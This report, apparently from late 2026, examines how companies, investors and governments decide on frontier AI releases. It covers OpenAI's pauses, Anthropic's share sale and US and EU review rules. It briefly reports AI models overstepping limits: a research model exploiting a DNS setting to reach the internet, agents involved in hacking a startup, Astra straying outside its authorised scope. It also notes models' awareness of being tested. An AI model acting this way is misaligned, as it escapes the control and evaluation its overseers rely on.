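The August pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that many research projects involving Astra or cyber abilities also remained on hold until they could meet a tougher standard. Amelia Glaese, the vice-president who oversees research and safety, set no end date and said teams would have to wait until their training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if abilities got ahead of safety work, and told a newsletter that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

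The September stop happened because a research model exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. The stop lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese news site ITHome, which summarises OpenAI's account. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Researchers don't have to build their own shutdown switch for each project, so one team's mistake is less likely to leave a model running.

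GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one of these cases in which OpenAI gave up a planned launch. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In November OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI also said that it now requires safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use) and that such requirements slow its releases.

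### Who made these decisions

Altman, Glaese and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the August pause in public. Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or his deputy would normally have made the decision. OpenAI's November post uses "we" for the pauses and for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which could mean anyone from a research manager to the board. Executives most likely acted on their own staff's findings, perhaps after consulting the board's committee. But the committee might instead have told them privately that it would block a release, and outsiders would have seen the same announcement.

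OpenAI was also under pressure after the attack on Hugging Face drew widespread scrutiny, though the company said its new measures were not solely a response to the attack. The recent departures of several senior safety and ethics staff added to the pressure. They included Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the shorter tests of 2025 as head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. A company preparing to sell shares to the public might fear another accident more than a short delay, but the sale also gives it a reason to keep releasing products.

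The order of events suggests that both the test findings and the pressure mattered. OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the attack on 20 July but announced the wider pause about four weeks later, after its tests of Astra. If public embarrassment had been the only cause, the company would probably have announced the pause sooner. Without the attack, however, it might have judged the same test results less severely.

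Toner, who had voted to remove Altman in 2023, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than aim for a fixed delay. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of AI, objected that a temporary pause by one company wasn't enough and that governments should step in. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment internally.

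Altman has thus stopped or restricted his own company's work, or at least accepted it when others did. It would be a harder test if the committee refused a launch that he wanted. If that has happened, OpenAI has not disclosed it.

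## Investors and commercial partners

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives its investors a vote on whether to release a model, so investors have to influence the decision by other means. They provide funding, and the largest, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are also the developers' cloud partners. Most of the public evidence concerns pressure on a company as a whole, with few known cases of an investor affecting a particular safety test or review.

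### Money, board seats and computing power

An investor can pay in instalments and tie each one to a milestone. If the milestone is a launch or a revenue target, executives have a reason to keep to the release date when testers ask for more time. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, part of which depends on milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. It is unclear whether any of these milestones involves a model release.

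SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, led a funding round for OpenAI of up to $40 billion in 2025, but could halve the sum if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. The condition didn't concern safety tests, but it indirectly led to a stronger check on releases. It hastened the restructuring, in which two attorneys general required a safety committee with the power to halt releases.

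An investor with a board seat can vote against delaying a release, and a board observer can argue against the delay but not vote. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI's board meetings for about seven months, until July 2024. There is no public account of the observer interfering with a test. Google and Amazon hold Anthropic shares that carry no general vote, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

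Suppliers of computing power could in principle slow down a developer by giving it less capacity, including for testing. OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft in 2025, with about 81% of its cost of revenue going to the company, according to leaked accounts described in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Anthropic buys from several suppliers, but some of them sell rival models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors these companies might favour their own products in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity. No supplier is publicly known to have used its capacity to influence a safety test.

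### Distribution and early access

A partner that resells a model wants a firm launch date, since it may have promised the model to its own customers. Partners can also affect who gets the model. Anthropic admits that its identity checks vary with how customers buy access, which could make it harder to keep out malicious users. Even a staged release can therefore reach unintended users through the least careful seller. Large customers have some power too. Anthropic's five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none accounted for more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

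Partners often receive a model before the public does, to build products with it. Early access let Microsoft run its unapproved test of GPT-4 in India. Microsoft also belonged to the joint safety panel it bypassed, so an investor with early access can be a reviewer as well as a source of pressure. A partner may also find faults the developer missed, and Amazon's report on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was part of the events around that model's withdrawal in June 2026.

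### How Sam Altman got his job back

Investors and staff showed how much power they had over OpenAI's board in November 2023. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and no investor had a seat on the board. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Their complaints included what he had told them about safety approvals. Altman returned to the company within five days.

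| Date | Who acted | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November | The four directors | Dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman as chair | Brockman resigned, and Mira Murati became interim chief executive |
| 18–19 November | Microsoft and venture investors | Pressed the board to take Altman back | Talks failed, and the board chose another interim chief, Emmett Shear |
| Night of 19–20 November | Microsoft | Offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new AI group | Staff had somewhere to go |
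| 20 November | Over 700 of about 770 employees | Threatened to join Microsoft unless the board resigned | The board faced losing nearly everyone who could build its models |
| 21 November | The directors and Altman | Negotiated a new board | Altman returned as chief executive |

OpenAI's board was able to ignore investors' appeals over the weekend. Refusing became much harder once the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft made that threat believable by offering them jobs and computing power. Employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty to Altman. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares in a deal valuing the company at about $86 billion, and the sale looked doubtful without him.

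Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had changed sides and signed the employees' letter. Adam D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft got its observer soon afterwards. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

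Nobody involved is known to have asked for a shorter test or an earlier launch. In 2024, OpenAI said a law firm's review had found that Sam Altman's dismissal did not result from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The new board commissioned the review and OpenAI published only a summary, so the finding isn't conclusive. Still, it would be wrong to describe the episode as investors overruling a safety evaluation.

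Sam Altman's dismissal and reinstatement in November 2023 probably affected later decisions at OpenAI. Any director who now considers dismissing a chief executive over a dangerous launch has to expect the staff and the largest partners to resist. The safety committee's power to halt a release is easier to use, because the committee can block one model without removing anybody.

### Pressure on Anthropic's warnings

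Some investors in Anthropic wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his public warnings about AI, according to a report in The Information that Axios relayed in August 2026. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible and that it was unclear who else in the industry would be willing or able to speak so candidly. None of these investors is named, and it isn't clear how many wanted the change in tone or whether they made any threats.

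Amodei kept speaking publicly, and in September he published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Anthropic then wrote in its October filing for its share sale that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing may still have softened the company's message. thezvi, who read it closely, complains that it discusses extinction only briefly and presents Anthropic as less willing to make real sacrifices for safety than the company has claimed elsewhere. Lawyers may be responsible for that, because a prospectus is a legal document.

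Investor pressure on what an executive says could eventually affect safety tests. Staff who see that investors dislike alarming statements may write a blander system card or choose tests that are less likely to produce frightening results. There is no public evidence that this happened at Anthropic.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon took part in a separate private sale of $26 billion. Some of Anthropic's suppliers therefore increased their stakes at the same time.

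The prospectus describes a process for delaying releases. A group inside Anthropic called the Frontier Red Team analyses each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The results may lead the company to delay a model, restrict access or withhold it from general use, as Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains. A safety and risk committee of the board helps to oversee this. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

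*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes a draft that Reuters saw in September, in which Anthropic wrote that models' possible awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. Anthropic also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company acknowledged in its October filing that new models could develop too quickly to leave enough time to evaluate and safeguard them. In effect, Anthropic has warned investors that it may release models faster than it can test them properly.

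Such candour has a legal purpose, because a company that omits a serious risk from its prospectus may later have to compensate shareholders. Lawyers therefore tend to include everything. Even so, risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages (28%), compared with 38 of more than 250 pages (about 15%) in the filing from SpaceX, which also develops AI models.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic also warned buyers that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value. The warning makes a delay easier to defend, since shareholders can't easily complain about something they were told to expect.

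### What Anthropic's directors owe, and to whom

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which changes its directors' duties. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors may therefore delay a profitable model for safety reasons, or release one if they decide that the balance favours it.

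Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company a holding worth $2 million is enough. If directors neglect public safety, members of the public harmed by a model can't sue to enforce the duty, and the investors who can may have gained from the neglect. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the legal form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it.

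The trust was supposed to fill this gap, but shareholders will find it hard to enforce its terms. Sharma reports that an outside investor or group must hold 10% of the relevant voting shares for at least a year before suing, and keep that stake until the case ends. At Anthropic's current valuation, the stake would probably cost more than $100 billion.

Outside shareholders have little power over the board either. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewrite of an Associated Press story, describes how Anthropic fills its seven board seats. The trust elects three directors. Ordinary shareholders elect another three, but the seven founders together have 50.1% of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, who also needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. If the founders vote together, outside investors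 such as pension funds can't elect a single director, so they can't replace the board's members to make launches faster or slower.

### What a delay would cost

The share price can still put pressure on executives and staff who own shares. Sharma, who has written a book about AI and boards, suggests that before approving a launch, directors ask the finance chief to work out what a 90-day delay would cost. Published figures allow a rough estimate for Anthropic. Its agreement with SpaceXAI, the largest monthly bill disclosed so far, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $9.3 billion over three months. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and has since received about $79 billion from the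 share sale. Its existing models would also keep earning money during the delay.

A three-month delay wouldn't threaten Anthropic's survival, but repeated delays might, because the company has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $250 billion over the coming years regardless of how much capacity it uses. The more immediate effect of a delay is slower growth. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company's money and voting rules make this promise easier to keep, but competition makes it harder. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use its models to build better ones.

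### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing the company's safety and alignment work, and said it was an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Stan, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, 2026).

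OpenAI postponed its share sale because of safety work, according to Altman, whereas the usual worry is that a coming sale will rush safety work. He may well have been sincere, since a newly listed company that keeps pausing its best models would have to explain each pause to the market. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, including a reported operating loss of nearly $21 billion in 2025 and the recent attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so outsiders can't compare what it tells investors about delays and testing with what Anthropic tells them.

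### Whether investors favour caution

Investors have good reasons to want careful testing. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any developer's model could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Anthropic also told them that it might discover dangerous abilities only after release and have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. The analyst Trevor Noren told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question about "model misbehavior" was whether the companies could keep growing.

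Safety may also help sell models. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) notes Amodei's argument that businesses want models they can easily understand and control. Anthropic told investors that it believed the market would reward safety, but that the returns on its spending were unclear.

The main weakness of this case is that shareholders, like the executive in the earlier example, would bear only part of the harm, since they can't lose more than they invested. In an invented example, a delay costs shareholders and society $20 billion each, a disaster costs society $10 trillion, and the developer is worth $2 trillion. Under the decision rule, shareholders who consider only their own losses would accept a risk of 20/2,020, or about 1%, while society would accept only 20/10,020, or about 0.2%. The shareholders would still want a fair amount of testing, but they would accept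 about five times as much risk as society would. The gap would be wider for shareholders who plan to sell within a year. It would be narrower for a pension fund invested across the whole economy, because the disaster would also hurt its other investments.

Anthropic told investors that its tests might not keep up, but its warnings didn't put off buyers of its shares. The company had expected a price of $70 to $78 and got $83, for more shares than it had first offered. This doesn't prove that the buyers ignored the risks, since they may have trusted Anthropic to manage them. Investors may reward caution in other ways, but here they didn't demand a lower price.

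### Investors in the White House

Two venture capitalists also held public office. When Donald Trump began his second term in 2025, he made David Sacks his AI "czar" and Sriram Krishnan his senior adviser on AI policy. Their expertise was in technology investments, not the technical evaluation of models, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Both stepped down in 2026, but Sacks now serves on Trump's technology advisory council, apparently the same council of science and technology advisers that Trump has asked for a report on AI's risks.

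Critics objected that an investor shouldn't shape rules that affect the value of his holdings. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still had stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI. Sacks, who worked under government ethics waivers, denied any conflict of interest, and his spokeswoman said public service had cost him money. His defenders could add that most people who know the industry well have invested or worked in it, and that without them the government would depend even more on what companies choose to show it.

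The waivers address the legal question of conflicts of interest better than the practical question of whether an official's ties to the industry influence him. An investor who sells his shares in a developer still has friends in the industry and probably expects to invest there again. It's also hard to predict how his interests would affect his decisions, because someone with money in one developer may gain when officials delay another. In October 2025 Sacks publicly accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain favourable regulation. This meant an official with a background in investing was pressuring a company over its warnings, though he may simply have believed the accusation. Neither he nor Krishnan is publicly known to have changed the testing or release of a particular model.

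## Government review before release

Until 2026, US officials had little say over AI launches and mostly received test results. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic made access agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The agreements left out the other leading developers and didn't provide for public reporting of the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 5 May 2026, NIST's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, later renamed CAISSI), announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Less than two months later, officials were commenting on which companies could first use a new OpenAI model.

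### A window of 14, 30 or 90 days

The administration had favoured a hands-off approach until Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model unusually good at exploiting software flaws. In May the White House was drafting an executive order that would give officials an early look at such models. *White House postpones executive order on AI*, by Gold and Holmes, reports that one version allowed officials up to 90 days before launch, while some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing the order with the White House.

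The difference affects how likely testers are to find a hazard. In the earlier example, where finding the hazard takes 60 days on average, testers would have a 21% chance of finding it in 14 days, 39% in 30 days and 78% in 90 days. But 90 days is a long time in this industry. OpenAI released Astra only eight weeks after the public launch of GPT-5.6.

After several postponements, Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing. He said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the text and feared it could be a "blocker" when the United States was leading China. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which allows up to 30 days. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* attributes weeks of delay to infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be.

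The 30-day period is much closer to what the companies wanted than to the 90 days in the draft. The companies may have persuaded the drafters, but Trump's stated objection was also a reason to shorten the period, and no public account explains how the drafters chose 30 days.

### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

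The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, designates these models after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the design of the process. The Commerce Department, where CAISI's testers work, has only a consulting role.

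Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The period ends when the first outside partners get the model, although press accounts often shorten this to 30 days before release. If those partners use it for two weeks before the public does, officials could get access as long as 44 days before the public launch. The order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply.

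Developers and officials also jointly select the trusted partners that get early access to a model, to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. A hospital or bank that gets the model first can repair its software before attackers have the same tool, but early access is also commercially valuable.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order sets no minimum standard that a model must meet before release and gives the government no power to delay a release. Under another clause, standard in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer that thought the NSA had wrongly designated its model would therefore need another legal basis to challenge the designation.

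The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says early access might help agencies discover vulnerabilities or ways to abuse a model before the public has it. It also warns that developers could decline to take part, that officials could define covered models too narrowly, and that the review could be too short to identify the risks. The order provides no new money. If agencies collect sensitive details about the best models, their computers become a more attractive target.

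### GPT-5.6, day by day

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready before the framework was. It comprised three models: Sol, the strongest; Terra, a cheaper one; and Luna, the cheapest.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May to late June | OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to officials, and Sam Altman had meetings with the White House in early June |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's strongest models |
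| 24 June | Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary |
| 25 June | The press reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the launch |
| 26 June | OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies whose names it had shared with the government |
| 7 July | A source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI announced the date late that night |
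| 8 July | Axios published its report of the clearance |
| 9 July | OpenAI released all three models to the public |

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Axios, it was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that Altman publicly called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected a limit of around 20 customers or government approval of each one.

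Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. Axios wrote that the government had approved the companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it supplied names and the government gave feedback. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI would have dropped any company that officials objected to. No such objection has become public, so it is unclear whether officials could veto a company or were consulted only as a courtesy.

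Whether the clearance amounted to permission is also disputed. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who called it a green light. A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Two weeks earlier, however, a source had told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved the model". Lutnick or the source may have been speaking loosely, but OpenAI's executives could reasonably have concluded from such a conversation that they needed approval.

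### What officials tested and what they negotiated

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before the clearance, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' account of the clearance mentions no required score or decisive finding. Administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites a Wall Street Journal story.

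OpenAI published much more about its own tests. Sol found bugs in Chromium (the open-source basis of the Chrome browser) and Firefox, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its Critical threshold for cyber ability. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that the models went beyond what users asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

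Officials had some technical grounds for caution. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of the public release, supports that description for Sol, which scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, compared with 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 47.9% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledged in June that benchmark thresholds couldn't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

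The same scores don't explain why Luna was restricted along with Sol and Terra. Luna scored 33.2% on ExploitBench, well below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. It did worse than GPT-5.5 on three of the four cyber benchmarks in the announcement. If the restrictions had been based on measured ability, OpenAI could have released Luna in June and held back only Sol and perhaps Terra. Officials may have asked for limits on all three because they share a name and a launch date, or OpenAI may have found it simpler to keep them together.

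The size of the preview, the companies in it and the date of the wider release were negotiable. OpenAI in effect gave up an open launch in June for a better chance of one in July. It said it accepted the limited preview because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", and that officials supported its plans for a broad launch unless the additional testing raised concerns.

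The bargain also gave testers more time. Thirteen days passed between the preview and the public release, and OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human red-teaming. It says it used the preview to strengthen the safeguards with help from partners and expert organisations. So the political request probably improved the testing somewhat, whatever the officials' motives. The delay also kept the models from defenders who could have used them to fix software, which was OpenAI's main complaint. The company said such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default".

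### The unpublished framework

The framework was supposed to replace the improvised GPT-5.6 review with a regular process. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House went over the finished version with invited companies at staff-level meetings on 4 August and had no plans to publish it.

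The order describes what the framework should contain. Developers who hand over a model need to know who in government may see it, how agencies will protect it from theft or disloyal employees, and what officials may do with what they learn. In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way. If it does, it might change the paperwork more than the tests.

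Secrecy is easiest to justify for the benchmark. If officials published the tasks, developers could train their models on them, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the government most. This is presumably why the order classifies the benchmarking process. It doesn't classify the framework, but a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order doesn't require publication, so the administration may withhold the framework. But it could probably publish the rules on confidentiality, and any complaints procedure, without helping anyone cheat on a test.

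In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking for the text of the framework for reviewing AI models before release. On 6 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators wanted to know how far industry had influenced it. A week later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished, and asked whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. There is no sign that it has been published since. On 3 December, the administration announced dates for the separate, voluntary White House Accord, including the hiring of external auditors by the end of the year, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* doesn't mention the framework.

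### The review of Astra

Astra was the first OpenAI flagship model to go through review after officials finished the framework. Shortly before its release, Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* that the administration had reviewed the model. He called the review voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." Axios reports no findings from the review and doesn't say how long officials had the model.

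Astra's limited release came 27 days after OpenAI's first warning about the model, so a review lasting the maximum 30 days would have had to begin before the warning. Officials might well have started that early, or they might have settled for a shorter review.

Altman called the process "productive", whereas in June he had told employees that the arrangement for GPT-5.6 was "not our preferred long term model". The process may have improved, since OpenAI no longer had to work out the rules in meetings. Altman also had good reason to be polite, because he gave the interview at a summit where he appeared on stage with Lutnick, and OpenAI would soon need officials' cooperation for its next model.

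### Is it a licence?

Critics argue that the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument on the day the GPT-5.6 preview opened, saying that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the system "a backdoor licensing regime", according to Roytburg and Nolan. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, complained that the system had no consistent rules and no firm limits on state power.

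A licence has some advantages over this arrangement. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, learn why an agency refused and appeal. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, objects that none of the reasoning behind the government's evaluations will be public. The Center for American Progress, on the left, imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election. That example is invented, and no evidence suggests that anyone has tried it, but under secret rules outsiders would have trouble finding out. (Adam Conner wrote both this critique and the October article on the framework, so the two aren't independent.)

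Defenders reply that companies take part by choice and that the order expressly rules out licensing. They can also argue that if a model can help attackers break into well-protected systems, a government that learns about it only from the launch announcement has no time to warn hospitals or protect its own networks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* takes a more favourable view of the order, mainly because of the benchmark. It says a government test that can measure when a model becomes dangerous is a sturdier foundation than President Biden's 2023 order offered. A later Congress could turn such a test into binding rules.

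Whether participation is voluntary depends on what happens to a developer that refuses. When OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, the Commerce Department's order had kept Anthropic's best models offline for two weeks. The Center for American Progress regards that order as an implicit threat to every other developer. According to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the order, so fear of a similar order can't explain all of its cooperation. But OpenAI also accepted restrictions that went further than it had expected. Clearer evidence that participation is voluntary would be a developer that declined a review, launched a powerful model and faced no retaliation, but no such case is publicly known.

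Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president couldn't lawfully require preclearance without authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. This supports the official claim that the order creates no licensing requirement. But a company that agrees to an informal request has no government order to challenge in court, so such requests may give officials influence over a launch that they would struggle to obtain openly.

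Several proposals in Congress would put the power into law. In October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the judge could do so only for an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The bill would give developers published criteria and an independent decision-maker, but it would also set a high threshold for suspension, and Anthropic, which wrote it, is a company it would regulate. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the government itself halt the deployment of dangerous models.

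### Why secrecy might favour large firms

The organisations that wrote to the White House in September argued that a secret framework entrenches the biggest developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the previews. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that critics feared officials were quietly deciding who gets a head start.

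A company that knows the terms can prepare the right documents during training, arrange secure access for officials and choose a launch date that allows for the review. Otherwise, it might finish a model, discover that officials want to see it and lose a month while its computing bills continue. It would also have to decide whether to volunteer without knowing what it was agreeing to. A large developer can keep experts in Washington for weeks, as OpenAI did, but a firm with 50 employees might not be able to spare them.

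Open-source developers can give a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, to selected partners first, but once they publish the weights they can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Officials therefore have more reason to review an open-source model before release, and its developer has more need to know how the review works.

The argument has limits, partly because only a few companies can currently build models with cyber abilities near those of Mythos, so many small firms may never need the framework. They can't be certain, though, because the threshold is classified. Open-source interests also had some representation. Nvidia, whose chief executive promotes open models, sent staff to the August meetings, and the White House said it was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft. Large firms also carry most of the burden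 of review, and OpenAI gave up an open launch of GPT-5.6. Their likely advantage is knowing the rules early, and the government could remove much of it by publishing the unclassified parts.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission's powers come from a statute, the European Union's AI Act, which has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The strictest ones, including testing and risk reduction, apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious and potentially widespread effects on matters such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This threshold is a crude measure of danger, but it is public, so developers can work out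 in advance whether the strictest duties are likely to apply.

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can conduct an evaluation only if it lacks enough information to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it is investigating systemic risks. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by sending the Commission an alert.

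Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer that refuses any of these requests, or denies access, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

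Developers have the right to be heard before the Commission decides against them, and they can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. But the courts are slow compared with the pace of AI releases, and a developer that wins two years later may have missed the model's entire commercial life. Executive Order 14409 gives developers no comparable rights.

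The AI Act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before launching a model, so its strongest powers will probably matter most once the model is on sale. Even without a statute, American officials had more influence over GPT-5.6 before its launch than the Commission normally has over a model at that stage. A developer might still delay a European release if it expects trouble with regulators.

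The Commission doesn't appear to have publicly fined a developer or ordered a model off the market in its first months with these powers. It may have requested documents or opened talks in private, and developers would have little reason to announce that.

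## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

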